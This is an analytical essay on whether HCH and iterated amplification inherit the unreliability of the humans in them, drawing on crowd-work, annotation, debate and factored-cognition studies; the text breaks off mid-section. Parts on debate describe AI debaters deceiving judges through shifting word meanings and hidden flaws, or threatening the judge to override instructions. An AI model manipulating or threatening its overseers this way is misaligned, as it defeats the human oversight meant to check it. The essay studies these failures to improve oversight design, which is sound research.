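# Does HCH inherit the unreliability of the people in it?

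## What HCH is and where it depends on people following instructions

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised recursive procedure for answering hard questions. A person receives a question, can ask copies of themselves about parts of it, and writes an answer after reading their replies. Each copy can do the same with its own part. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH* as a precise way to state what a person would conclude after far more thought than one person can give to any question.

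HCH matters to AI safety because developers train AI systems by showing them what to do or scoring what they do, and both methods fail when nobody can do the task or recognise a good result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Many people working together through HCH might be able to judge such work where one person cannot, and a developer could then train a model on their judgments. The argument that the result is safe assumes that these people do the job the designers gave them, but real people sometimes skip a step or decide that they know better than the designers.

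### One question through the tree

One example question from Christiano and colleagues is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. H, the human at the top of the tree, receives the question and can look at parts of the two plans. H writes down three subquestions instead of trying to settle the question alone. The subquestions are which design serves riders better, which costs less overall, and what could go wrong with each.

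Every subquestion goes to a fresh copy of H, who sees only that subquestion, not the discussion around it. The copy who gets the question about cost splits it again, into construction, maintenance, disruption from building work, and how to weigh spending now against spending later. The copy who gets construction asks what comparable projects cost, and then how this project differs from them. Eventually a copy gets a question small enough to answer without asking anyone else, such as the price of one tram line in another city.

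The answers then pass back up. The copy working on construction turns the prices into an estimate for each design. The copy above adds the other costs and returns, say, "A costs a fifth less over thirty years". The H at the top reads this alongside the other answers, "B serves the outer districts far better" and "no serious risk in either", decides how much better service to the outer districts matters compared with the savings, and returns "B". That last step is a value judgment, and so is the choice further down of how to weigh present costs against future ones.

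A call is one use of H on one question. A tree in which every H asks three subquestions, down to three levels below the top, takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 calls. With ten levels, it takes 88,573. In every call the designers want much the same from H: split the question sensibly, use the answers that come back, and answer only the question asked. H can fail at any of these. For example, the copy asked about maintenance might guess from memory, or reply that the city should spend the money on hospitals.

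Christiano's own definition has no bottom level. It describes a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that more than one machine may fit this description, and that some of them may be weird. For example, if Hugh always types the question into the machine unchanged and copies out its reply, then any reply fits. A tree with a bottom level avoids this problem because H has to answer alone at that level.

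Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, calls the tree just described "weak HCH" and uses "strong HCH" for a variant in which the copies can also talk to one another directly and read and write a shared memory. According to Zhu, Christiano had come to mean the strong version, while most other people meant the weak one. Failures are easier to trace in the weak version, since an H who goes wrong can affect others only through the subquestions they send down and the answer they send up. With a shared memory, errors could also spread through what an H writes there.

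### From the tree to a trained model

Nobody can employ 88,573 copies of a person to answer each question. Iterated amplification, the method Christiano and colleagues propose, approaches the tree one level at a time and uses a model in place of everything below that level. It alternates between amplification and distillation.

Amplification combines many calls to a weaker answerer into a slower, stronger one. To answer a question, a person H asks the current model X a series of subquestions, reading each reply before asking the next, and then writes the final answer. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this team of one person and several copies of X. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the shorter symbol Amp(M) for the same thing, where M is the model.

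Distillation trains a fast model, X, to reproduce what the slow team does. X can learn by imitation, predicting the team's answers, or by reward, maximising a score defined by the team's judgments. The improved X then joins the next team, and the cycle repeats. In the first rounds X answers at random and doesn't help, but H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. X then becomes useful on slightly harder questions, which H and X answer together, and X learns those answers too. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, though it need not reason through the steps that such a team would take.

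H's time is expensive, so in the 2018 design a second model, H′, stands in for H when producing most of the training data. Christiano and colleagues record every choice H makes on a sample of questions (which subquestions to ask, what final answer to give) and train H′ to predict those choices. X then learns from the answers that H′ and X produce together, so H's habits, good or bad, reach X through H′.

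The experiments by Christiano and colleagues could not show what happens when H disobeys, because H was a program. They set five algorithmic tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 and repeatedly applying a permutation. A hand-coded algorithm split the tasks and combined the results, and they called it between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. X learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers. This is good evidence that the training loop can be stable with no outside check on correctness, but it is no evidence either way about people. The paper acknowledges this limit on the related question of whether humans can split real tasks at all. OpenAI, where the three researchers worked, said in its announcement that using an actual human "introduces complications" and that it had not yet tried this.

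William Saunders divides the safety of Christiano's approach into two questions: whether HCH is safe and, if so, whether iterated amplification produces a model that stays close enough to HCH to be safe too. A commenter on Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) similarly distinguishes the "target" from "hitting the target", and gives evolution as a warning, because genetic fitness was a fine target but selecting for it produced humans, who pursue other things.

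Unreliable people affect the answers to both questions. If the people in the tree depart from their instructions, HCH itself changes, and a perfect copy of it would reproduce those departures. A model trained on a record that contains departures may also generalize from them in its own way. Imitation is imperfect even when H follows instructions. In the experiments, X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it imitated.

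Debate, a related method, also depends on a person following instructions. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents answer the same question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks the winner. The method relies on the claim that, in this zero-sum game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the agents learn to win, and the judge decides what wins. The judge's instructions may be only to pick whichever agent made the more useful statement, provided it is true. A judge who rewards the more agreeable speaker trains agents to be agreeable. The first debate experiment also used a program in place of the human, an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debating agents chose six pixels for it.

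### Three pictures of the person in the tree

Saunders thinks that one common way of picturing H gives people the wrong reasons for trusting HCH. He sets it beside two others.

In the common picture, H is Bob, a worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Bob gets a question of reasonable length in plain language, thinks briefly, sends subquestions to other workers, and turns their replies into an answer. The reasons to trust this system are that Bob means well, thinks in human concepts, and writes in a language that others can monitor. Saunders finds these reasons incomplete. Such a system might be safer than one with no humans in it, but as it grew it could hand control to an unsafe computation, on purpose or by accident, and Bob's good character doesn't rule that out.

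In the second picture, H is a lookup table and there is no Bob. A team of safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million possible queries that, in their view, capture all human reasoning. Beside each query, they write the subquestions to ask and simple code to combine the answers. The reasons for trust are what the team knows, what it has proved about the table and how the table has performed in trials.

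The overseer's manual is an intermediate case. Alice's team writes rules for splitting questions and combining answers, and Bob studies the rules and applies them while the team monitors his work. Bob is in effect a compressed version of the full lookup table, which would be too long to write. Saunders compares him to a translator, because nobody could list the German for every ten-word English sentence, but one can train a person to produce it on demand.

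The safety argument for the manual therefore assumes that the rules lead to safe answers when applied at every point in the tree, and that Bob does apply them at every point. Alice's expertise, proofs and trials of the method support only the first assumption. The second is guaranteed with a lookup table, but Bob could get bored or have second thoughts. Wherever he doesn't follow the rules, Alice's analysis no longer describes what happens, and safety depends on his good intentions. This is the Mechanical Turk argument, which Saunders judged too weak to rely on.

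Saunders assumes that Alice's team has run many experiments with people like Bob and understands the range of things they do after reading the manual. This is a weaker and more reasonable assumption than perfect obedience. If Alice knows that workers get a certain type of question wrong, she can rewrite the rule or send the question elsewhere. But her experiments cover only some of the questions Bob may see.

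*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* considers attacks, meaning inputs that would corrupt any H who read them, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, and that a corrupted H might pass on. Christiano's remedy is to let H see only small inputs from a limited set. He speculated that 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10⁸ combinations. Alice's table also has 10⁸ entries, which a large team could perhaps check. Long before the table reached 10³⁰ entries, no team could write it or test Bob on more than a tiny fraction of it. A manual is therefore most useful where nobody can check whether people follow it on every question.

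Restricting the inputs also makes the instructions stranger. Saunders notes that an H who sees only a few words at a time is required not to use the tacit knowledge that people bring to a task when they see all of it. This rules out some steps that would seem sensible. For example, to work out what action the user wants, a person might first ask what the user's values are, and then which action is best by those values. Saunders rejects this split because it yields an action tuned to an approximate model of the user, which may be wrong, and so is not corrigible. (A corrigible system, roughly, stays cautious about whether it is really helping and open to correction by the people it serves.) A worker who split the question this way would break the rule, even though the work would look good.

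Wei Dai, a regular commenter on Christiano's proposals, objected that the lookup table and the manual give up an advantage of the first picture. Daniel Dewey had argued that Christiano's approach was attractive because a system that learns to reason in ways humans endorse might cope with problems no researcher had foreseen, whereas formal research programmes have to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance. Wei Dai asked whether the project was not back to relying on researchers to foresee everything if the humans merely unpack a table that Alice wrote.

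Saunders replied that this was true to some extent, but that a person can do things a table cannot. For example, Bob will notice a typo in a question and answer what the writer meant. Alice's team can give the table some of the same robustness by adding misspelt versions of every question, or a thousand sanity checks. Saunders granted that people who see only small inputs can notice and correct only some errors, and that the team still needs a process that can catch every way the reasoning might go wrong. He thought this task could be easier than that of the formal programmes, but still tricky.

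Wei Dai's point seems right as far as it goes, and Saunders's answer to it has a drawback that neither of them mentions in the exchange. Bob is more useful than the table because he can use judgment. But if he is free to repair a typo in the manual, he can also decide that a rule does not fit the case in front of him, and it is hard to write a manual that allows the repair without also allowing him to overrule it. The more Alice relies on Bob to improve on her analysis, the less fully she can analyse his behaviour in advance, and the weaker the premise that the manual governs the tree.

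When a critic worried about what H might want, Christiano replied that H is a process that real people run, not a human isolated from the world. He compared it to existing work with outside contractors, in which contractors and the people structuring the model discuss the labelling, argue over disagreements, and go through tricky cases together. He accepted that unmonitored contractors will sometimes do sloppy work. He also accepted that people can diverge from what the designers want in systematic ways that are worse than random, but said that designers can monitor for this. The critic conceded that he had been thinking too much of a lone human.

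This correction is fair, so H here means either a person or an organised human process. A second reader catches much of what a tired first reader misses. But management helps most with the questions that managers look at, and less where the manager would have departed from the instructions in the same way as the worker.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* goes further and warns against picturing humans in the boxes of the tree at all. Each box should hold a corrigible assistant, such as a question-answering system that its makers have kept too limited to be dangerous. Christiano endorsed the document as a reasonable account of his views. Human lapses still enter through the training data, because the assistant learned its conduct from human answers or human approval, much as H′ learned from H.

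### A notation for departures

Let x be a question together with the instruction that applies to it, and let h be a person. Let p(x,h) be the chance that h departs from the instruction in x, and let p(x) be the average of p(x,h) over all the people who might receive the question.

A departure is a breach of the instruction as its writers intended it, so Bob's silent correction of a typo does not count. A departure also differs from a mistake, since someone can follow the manual faithfully and still get the cost of a tram line wrong, or ignore the manual and get it right. In Christiano's original definition every copy is Hugh, so only p(x,Hugh) matters and there is nothing to average. A project that hires many workers has to consider the average, p(x).

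The failure rate ε is the average of p(x) over a stated distribution of questions, which is the share of calls on which people don't do as instructed. Very different patterns of failure can have the same ε. Suppose 100 workers each answer the same 100 questions, and their 10,000 calls are arranged in a grid with a row for each worker and a column for each question. If workers depart from their instructions on 100 of these calls, ε is 1% wherever in the grid those calls fall.

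| Kind of failure | In symbols | Where the 100 departures lie |
|---|---|---|
| Careless person | p(x,h) is high on every x, for a particular h | All in one worker's row |
| Random failure | p(x) is small for every x, and one person's lapse does not make another's more likely | Scattered over the grid |
| Systematic non-compliance | p(x) is above one half for some x | All in one question's column |

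A manager can find the careless worker by comparing rows, then retrain or replace them. The full column is harder to find. It shows up only if the question is in the sample, several people answer it, and somebody knows what the instruction required. In HCH, the question may be missing from the sample because the Hs in the tree write most of the questions. Christiano and colleagues warn that the training questions must cover the subquestions that arise along the way as well as the questions of interest. Similarly, a rate ε measured on questions like the one about the transit system need not hold for the fragments that reach an H several levels down.

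When p(x) is above one half, designers who put x to somebody will usually get a departure. This threshold leaves a gap, since a question with p(x) = 0.3 is neither safe nor systematic in this sense. The value of p(x) also doesn't show why people depart. It is high if most workers misread a badly worded rule, and equally high if most of them understand the rule but judge that something else matters more, which is deliberate override. The two columns in the grid would look identical, and the only way to tell them apart would be to ask the workers.

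## How well people follow instructions, alone and in trees

Most of the evidence on how often people follow instructions comes from survey respondents, crowd workers and annotators, because few experiments have put people in anything like HCH. The studies set different tasks and count failures differently, so their failure rates can't be averaged into a single ε. They do show whether failures are spread across workers and questions or concentrated in particular workers or questions.

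### Attention checks in surveys

Survey researchers often include a question that tests only whether respondents have read the instructions. One version asks for a favourite colour, but the instructions say to select both red and green regardless. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances put four such checks into an online survey in 2011. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed the results for about 380 respondents. Depending on the check, 19% to 31% of them failed.

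The same people tended to fail repeatedly, so these failures are not random in the sense defined above. The correlation between any two checks was between 0.41 and 0.47, whereas independent lapses would give zero. For example, 19% of respondents failed the colour check, and 19% failed a similar one about their current feelings. The correlation between those two was 0.44, which means that someone who failed the first had about a 55% chance of failing the second, compared with about 11% for someone who passed it. Much of the failure therefore comes from a careless minority.

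Checks are an imperfect measure of carelessness, since attentive people sometimes misread and inattentive people sometimes guess right. In a second experiment that Nakamura and Imai reanalysed, 2,454 people received ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three comprehension questions. About 82% got each question right, but only 66% got all three. Allowing for error in the questions, Nakamura and Imai estimate that 84% had taken in the advice. A project that dismissed everyone who missed a question would therefore lose about a third of its people, although only about a sixth had failed to take in the advice.

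Some survey respondents fail even trivial checks. *Perception of Digital Privacy Protection* (2024) describes a survey that included checks such as asking whether 2 plus 3 equals 17. On one check, 14.28% of respondents failed, compared with about 10% on similar checks in an earlier study.

*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot talked with participants about immigration, framing group identity in one of several ways. A later check tested whether participants had registered the framing, and 65.2% of those who heard about a common identity failed. Two coders, who did not know which version each participant had seen, classified the conversations and found that the chatbot had generally kept to its instructions. The researchers then decided to accept both "dual identity" and "common identity" as correct answers for that group,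 and the failure rate fell to 34.8%.

In the notation above, this check had p(x) above one half. The most likely cause is that the two answers were hard to tell apart, and if so, accepting both was reasonable. But the episode shows that when most people fail the same question, a project may decide the question was at fault and change the answer key. If the rule had been right, changing the key would have hidden a systematic failure.

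### Crowd workers and chatbots

A request not to use a chatbot is a more direct test of obedience, because workers who ignore it usually do so knowingly. In one of the first estimates of chatbot use, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise research abstracts. That figure includes all use, whether or not it was forbidden.

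A second experiment varied what workers were told. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave a similar task to 720 workers on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. They randomly assigned the workers to nine versions of the task and used a classifier to estimate how many summaries came from a language model. The estimate was 27.6% with no restrictions, and still 24.0% even when workers were directly asked not to use language models.

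The request seems to have changed what workers admitted more than what they did. In a follow-up survey, 15.8% of the unrestricted workers said they had used ChatGPT, compared with 3.0% of those who had received the direct request. Across all nine versions, strict tests (implausibly fast work, or text visibly pasted from ChatGPT) identified 31 workers, only 11 of whom admitted using it. Asking workers why they departed from an instruction might show whether they misread it or deliberately overrode it, but their answers will not always be true.

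The summaries that broke the rule were also better by one measure. Those that the classifier marked as machine-written kept 40.1% of the essential keywords in the original abstract, compared with 31.2% for the rest. An earlier study found that this measure tracks human ratings of quality. A manager who judged workers only by their summaries would have favoured the disobedient ones. A worker can disobey an instruction and still produce a better answer whenever the instruction serves a purpose that the answer doesn't show, such as ensuring that a person does the work.

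More recent figures vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 respondents on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for copying questions and pasting in long passages, or for admitting they used AI. Everyone had a platform approval rate above 98%, but neither group had been asked to avoid AI. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific respondents to agree not to use it, they flagged nobody, but in groups this small the fall from 8% to zero is not statistically significant.

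The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026), relies on direct observation. It obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them with 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1.00% of the submissions. About 68% of them had used it for at least one submission, but the 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

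This 1% doesn't measure disobedience either, because Sehgal and colleagues usually could not tell whether a study allowed AI. It also leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers used too. But the histories showed that some studies explicitly banned AI. Of the AI-assisted submissions to those studies, researchers had reviewed 60, and they approved and paid for all of them.

The gap between 24% and 1% comes partly from the different questions people faced. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarisation because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model, whereas Sehgal and colleagues covered more than 127,000 studies of every kind. HCH may contain many similarly tempting questions, since an H who has to condense several replies into one answer is doing something close to summarisation.

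Chatbot use depends partly on the person, since a few people account for most of it, and partly on the task. People who break the rule independently can also give the same answer if they consult the same few models. Xu and Malkin asked respondents whom they would like to have dinner with. Of 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other respondents named a scientist.

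### Annotators and trained operators

Annotating is more like following the overseer's manual than answering a survey is, because annotators apply written rules to one case after another. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) describes people marking errors in computer-written basketball reports. Under the guidelines, a wrong day of the week was a "Name" error, but some annotators marked it as a "Word" error. When both numbers in a score such as 30-20 were wrong, some recorded one error instead of the required two.

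Both departures recurred, which suggests that the rules went against how some people naturally sort such errors. The project settled disagreements by taking the annotation that matched the guidelines, even where other annotators had agreed on something else. That works if somebody knows the rule and at least one annotator has followed it. When all the annotators depart from the rule in the same way, there is no disagreement to prompt anyone to look it up.

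*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually report only a label, so it is hard to know whether they followed the guidelines or their own criteria. It instead has annotators record which guidelines they relied on. In HCH, Alice could require Bob to cite the rule behind each step. She would then catch honest misreadings, but Bob could still decide on other grounds and cite a rule afterwards.

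Trained operators do much better than crowd workers, at least according to published estimates. Human reliability analysis is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often such people err. In their 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimate the chance of omitting an item from a long written procedure at about 3 in 1,000 if the operator ticks off each step, and 1 in 100 if not. If operators should use a written procedure but do not, the estimate is 1 in 20. These numbers rest heavily on expert judgment, so they are weaker evidence than a count of real errors.

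Swain and Guttmann defined several levels of dependence between one action and the next, rather than assuming that failures are independent. At the level they called high, a step that normally fails with probability N fails with probability (1+N)/2 if the step before it failed. If N is 3 in 1,000, the chance of a second failure rises to about one half. A low error rate for a single trained person is therefore weak evidence of how often two closely connected people fail together.

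### Causes and remedies

The departures described so far have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The simplest is a slip, where someone knows the rule and means to follow it but loses concentration. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, a person who checks a stream of AI actions that are nearly all fine will struggle to stay alert for the rare bad one. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited attention among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Slips can be nearly random, though everyone is more likely to make them on a dull or long task.

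People more often share a misreading, because a confusing sentence confuses many readers in the same way. The identity check that 65.2% of one group failed is probably an example. Workers shirk because they want to be paid for less effort. Secret chatbot use is mostly shirking, though some workers may believe that the chatbot's summary will serve the researcher better.

People can also follow the words of an instruction while defeating its purpose. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024), a Google DeepMind researcher who used to study how people learn to exploit loopholes, gives the example of a parent who tells a child that nothing should be on the floor when the parent comes back. The child piles all the toys on the bed. This is a departure under the definition used here, because it breaches the instruction as the parent intended it. An attention check won't detect it, since finding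 the loophole requires reading the instruction closely. A loophole may well be a shared failure, because the gap is in the wording that everyone receives.

Deliberate refusal, in which a person understands an instruction and its purpose but still declines to follow it, hardly figures in these studies. Being asked for a favourite colour or a summary of a medical abstract gives no one a serious reason to object. The low rates in some of the studies therefore do not show that deliberate refusal would be rare on questions where people have strong views.

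The measured remedies mostly target inattention and shirking:

| Remedy | Where | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop people who fail one attention check | Survey respondents, calculated from the correlation in Nakamura and Imai | 19% fail a second check | 11% |
| Ask directly for no language models | Summaries on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues | 27.6% use one | 24.0% |
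| Show the source text as an image | Same experiment | 27.6% | 21.5% |
| Disable copying and pasting | Same experiment | 27.6% | 24.1% |
| Ask directly and show an image | Same experiment | 27.6% | 15.9% |
| Ask directly and disable copying and pasting | Same experiment | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Disable copying and pasting | Drone survey on Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin | 83.7% flagged | At least 27.5%, by a different test |
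| Remove the 5% of workers with the most assisted submissions | All tasks on Prolific, Sehgal and colleagues | 1.00% assisted | 0.40% |

Combining a request with making disobedience harder worked better than either did alone, but it had drawbacks. People who can't shirk in one way may shirk in another. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 29.4% of the responses on Mechanical Turk were poor when respondents could not paste. Some respondents answered open questions with "yes" or "no", and one answered a question about data policy with "traffic jam". Also, 13.7% of responses arrived without keystroke data, which suggests that those respondents had tampered with the page. In the summary experiment, the direct request lowered by 6.2% the share of keywords that human-written summaries retained.

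The large benefit of screening by person in the last row of the table depends on hindsight, because a project would have to identify the 21 heaviest users before they did the work. Xu and Malkin's results on Mechanical Turk show that a platform's approval rating doesn't identify such people. The payments that Sehgal and colleagues observed suggest that this is because researchers seldom reject the submissions that should lower the rating. Planted questions give a manager better evidence if they resemble the real work. Respondents whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using a chatbot did worse than the others on a multiple-choice comprehension check (67.4% correct against 90.9%), even though the leading chatbots could answer it. They probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

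None of these experiments varied pay or training. Sehgal and colleagues found that better-paid submissions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, after adjusting for task length and the worker's general use of ChatGPT. This is only an association, and perhaps better-paid tasks are the sort that chatbots help with, but it gives no reason to expect that higher pay alone would make people follow instructions better. As for training, the nuclear figures suggest that ticking off steps reduces omissions about threefold, but they concern people with years of practice on a fixed procedure, whereas an H in the tree may meet a new kind of question on every call.

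### People judging parts of an argument

The experiments with people in trees are older and tested whether people could do the work. William Saunders and four colleagues at Ought, a research organisation, studied what they called factored cognition, in which each person does a small piece of a larger mental task with little context. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell a true claim from a false one.

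In Ought's experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built a small tree of subclaims and supporting quotes, and a second expert added quotes that undermined it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true given the evidence shown. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. It analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments, with at least four judges per step.

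The method had modest success. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When Ought tuned the rules for combining judgments to avoid accepting false claims, accuracy was 65% for trees with one layer of quotes and 69% for trees that also had subclaims, a difference too small to show that the extra layer helped. But Ought chose those rules after seeing the data, and under other rules accuracy for the deeper trees fell as low as 55%.

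Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Much of that variation could be individual noise, which Ought had expected to smooth out by pooling judgments. But some errors were common to most judges. In one analysis, a step passed only if the 25th-percentile judgment exceeded 50%, so roughly three-quarters of its judges had to think it more likely true than not. Nine false claims still passed. Ought found that in eight of those cases, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

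In one tree, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the political statement was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer in fact cared about the film's artistic approach to history. The second expert could not point out the gap in the argument because the rules allowed only quotes from the review as rebuttals, and no quote showed it.

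These judges may have followed their instructions perfectly. They were asked how likely a claim was given some evidence, and they answered wrongly. This is a failure of competence, and it would remain in a tree where ε was zero. We can learn little about compliance from the experiment because Ought did not separately record whether judges read every quote or used only the material on the screen. The results still depend on compliance in a few places. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, so some had context that the design meant to withhold. Ought tried to avoid this when scheduling, asked participants whether it had happened, and dropped the judgments of those who said yes. That remedy depends on honest answers, which the workers in the summary experiment often did not give.

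Ought reviewed the 21 trees that this analysis misclassified and found that in eight of them the truth of the main claim was doubtful, although the instructions called for near certainty. The finished trees don't show whether the experts had followed the instructions. An expert may have sincerely thought the claim was 90% likely, and so followed them but misjudged the review, or may have disregarded them and settled for a vaguer claim to finish the job.

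Trees built from people alone also don't show how H handles a model's answers, which matters in amplification, where a model answers H's subquestions. Bridgers describes tests in which people rated the factual accuracy of AI responses with help from an AI fact-checker. Such help can raise accuracy overall yet leave raters doing worse than they would have alone when the assistant is wrong. If H's job includes weighing the model's replies, an H who simply accepts them isn't doing that job. Since every H consults the same model, its mistakes will tend to mislead many of them on the same question.

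### Judges in debate trials

Debate needs far fewer people than HCH. A tree with 30 nodes takes 30 people if no one is to know the whole context, whereas a debate takes two debaters and a judge. Beth Barnes, who ran debate trials at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety research podcast, that this was one reason for studying debate first. In her trials, people with some knowledge of physics played the AI systems and argued over physics problems, and Mechanical Turk workers who knew little physics judged the debates.

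The trials mainly exposed ways for a dishonest debater to win against a judge who was trying to be fair. In free-form debate, a debater whose argument contained a flaw could avoid every attempt to identify the flaw. Debaters could also exploit ambiguous words. In a problem about icebergs with different things inside them, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. Each part looked sound to a judge who saw it alone.

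Barnes and her colleagues responded with a rule they called cross-examination. With AI debaters, one can save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which meaning would now be convenient, so the debater can no longer switch between meanings. The rule is hard to test with people because nobody can save a copy of a human debater. UK AISI notes that more recent human trials, such as the one by Michael and colleagues in 2023, have not used it.

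A second difficulty remained after the rules changed. A dishonest debater may build a long argument containing a mistake that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find. Barnes's team had constructed such arguments and thought they looked effective, but had not firmly shown by experiment that people could produce them reliably.

Later trials also measured accuracy. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they lacked time to read. In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges who could not read the full story were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be lying. That is encouraging for debate as a way to inform a willing judge, but the accuracy figure does not distinguish errors by judges who misjudged the arguments from errors by judges who ignored the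 rules.

Barnes told Filan that her team's experiments and theory had basically assumed that judges would follow the instructions as written. She expected real judges to follow them imperfectly, and worried that a debater might persuade a judge that following them was a bad idea. She imagined a debater who stops discussing the question and tells the judge that picking the other side will make the judge suffer horribly. Her team hoped that short statements and checks for suspicious rhetoric would prevent this, but had not yet thought much about the problem.

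She also described a milder version that already happens among people. In American policy debate, some teams argue that the judges have an ethical duty to vote for them, whatever the facts of the motion. Such an argument can succeed precisely because the judge is conscientious. Unlike the carelessness in survey data, this departure from instructions is one the debater chooses words to produce. If one such speech works on most judges, the debater has deliberately created a column in the grid.

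### Discretion in bureaucracies

Large organisations offer a different sort of evidence, since they have been dividing work among people for centuries. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that optimism about HCH comes partly from a mistaken idea of why bureaucracies fail. In the bureaucracies he had worked in or around, subordinates had a great deal of freedom in practice, because no instruction covers every odd case and the people at the top have no time to settle them all. He compares this to the law, where legislatures write statutes but judges must still decide what they mean.

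Wentworth's explanation is that people are bad at finding clean ways to divide a problem. A boss can explain the whole task in reasonable detail and still get back the solution to a slightly different one, which he says happens constantly in software engineering. He thinks most people in bureaucracies mean well, so giving everyone in the tree the same good values would not fix this. In his experience, organisations that exist to inform one person at the top, such as intelligence services, do no better.

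Another participant in the discussion replied that HCH can correct such errors in ways a company could not afford. H could give a whole hard question to many teams instead of splitting it immediately, have them try different approaches, and have others criticise the results. At every step, an H could ask whether the question was ambiguous and follow a pointer back to its writer for missing context. The tree could devote more than 99% of its effort to such checks. The participant was also imagining H as a carefully chosen team with good tools, and thought that real bureaucracies lacked both the shared values and the budget for so much checking.

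Wentworth answered that HCH will do all this only if the people in it think to do it and know how. If the method's safety depends on H asking certain questions, the designers should list those questions in advance so that others can evaluate the plan. Someone watching the tree will not notice what it has overlooked unless they already know what to look for. The other participant agreed that there was a long unwritten list of things H must do, but said this was the reason for having people in the tree, since designers who could write the list would hardly need H.

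The reply is strongest when somebody notices the ambiguity. An H who is unsure whether "maintenance" includes replacing old trams can ask, and asking takes little effort in HCH. But most people who misread an instruction in the studies above probably had no such doubt. An annotator who counts "30-20" as one error sees no reason to ask, and Ought's judges did not know that evidence was missing. Extra checks would help only if the checkers read the instruction differently, but they are further copies of H or members of the same workforce.

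The participant's pointers for passing context along belong to strong HCH, in which copies can communicate more freely. They also work against Christiano's remedy for corrupting inputs, which was to let each H see only a few words. An H who can reopen the whole history of a question is more likely to understand what the writer intended, but that history may also contain the misleading argument that the restriction was meant to keep out. Without the history, H has to guess the purpose of a fragment such as "total cost, excluding disruption".

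Wentworth's evidence is personal experience and includes no rates. It also concerns subordinates interpreting vague orders, which is slightly different from disobeying them. In terms of the overseer's manual, the rules don't cover the case, so p(x) has no clear value and Bob can't settle what to do by obeying. Alice can leave fewer gaps by writing more rules, but then Bob has more text to misread and more cases in which a rule written for something else seems not to fit.

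## How random failures spread through the tree, and what voting does about them

Someone who ignores an instruction only once in a thousand calls is more reliable than almost anyone in those studies. A tree of such people can still fail most of the time, because its answer depends on so many calls.

Take a tree in which every H asks ten subquestions, with three levels below the top. It needs 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 calls. Suppose that failures are random and ε is 0.1%. Call an answer bad if it differs, in a way that matters, from the one the tree would have given had everyone followed instructions. If one failure anywhere is enough to make the final answer bad, the tree succeeds only when all 1,111 calls go well, so it fails with chance

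1 − (1 − ε)^1111 = 1 − 0.999^1111 ≈ 67%.

These numbers are only an illustration, but 0.1% is not pessimistic. Swain and Guttmann estimated an error rate of 0.3% for operators who tick off each step, and at that rate the same tree would fail about 96% of the time.

### How far a bad answer travels

Many failures would do no harm further up the tree. If the copy that was asked about maintenance replies that the city should spend the money on hospitals, the H above will probably notice and ask again. A maintenance figure guessed from memory is harder to spot, but the error may be too small to change which transit design wins.

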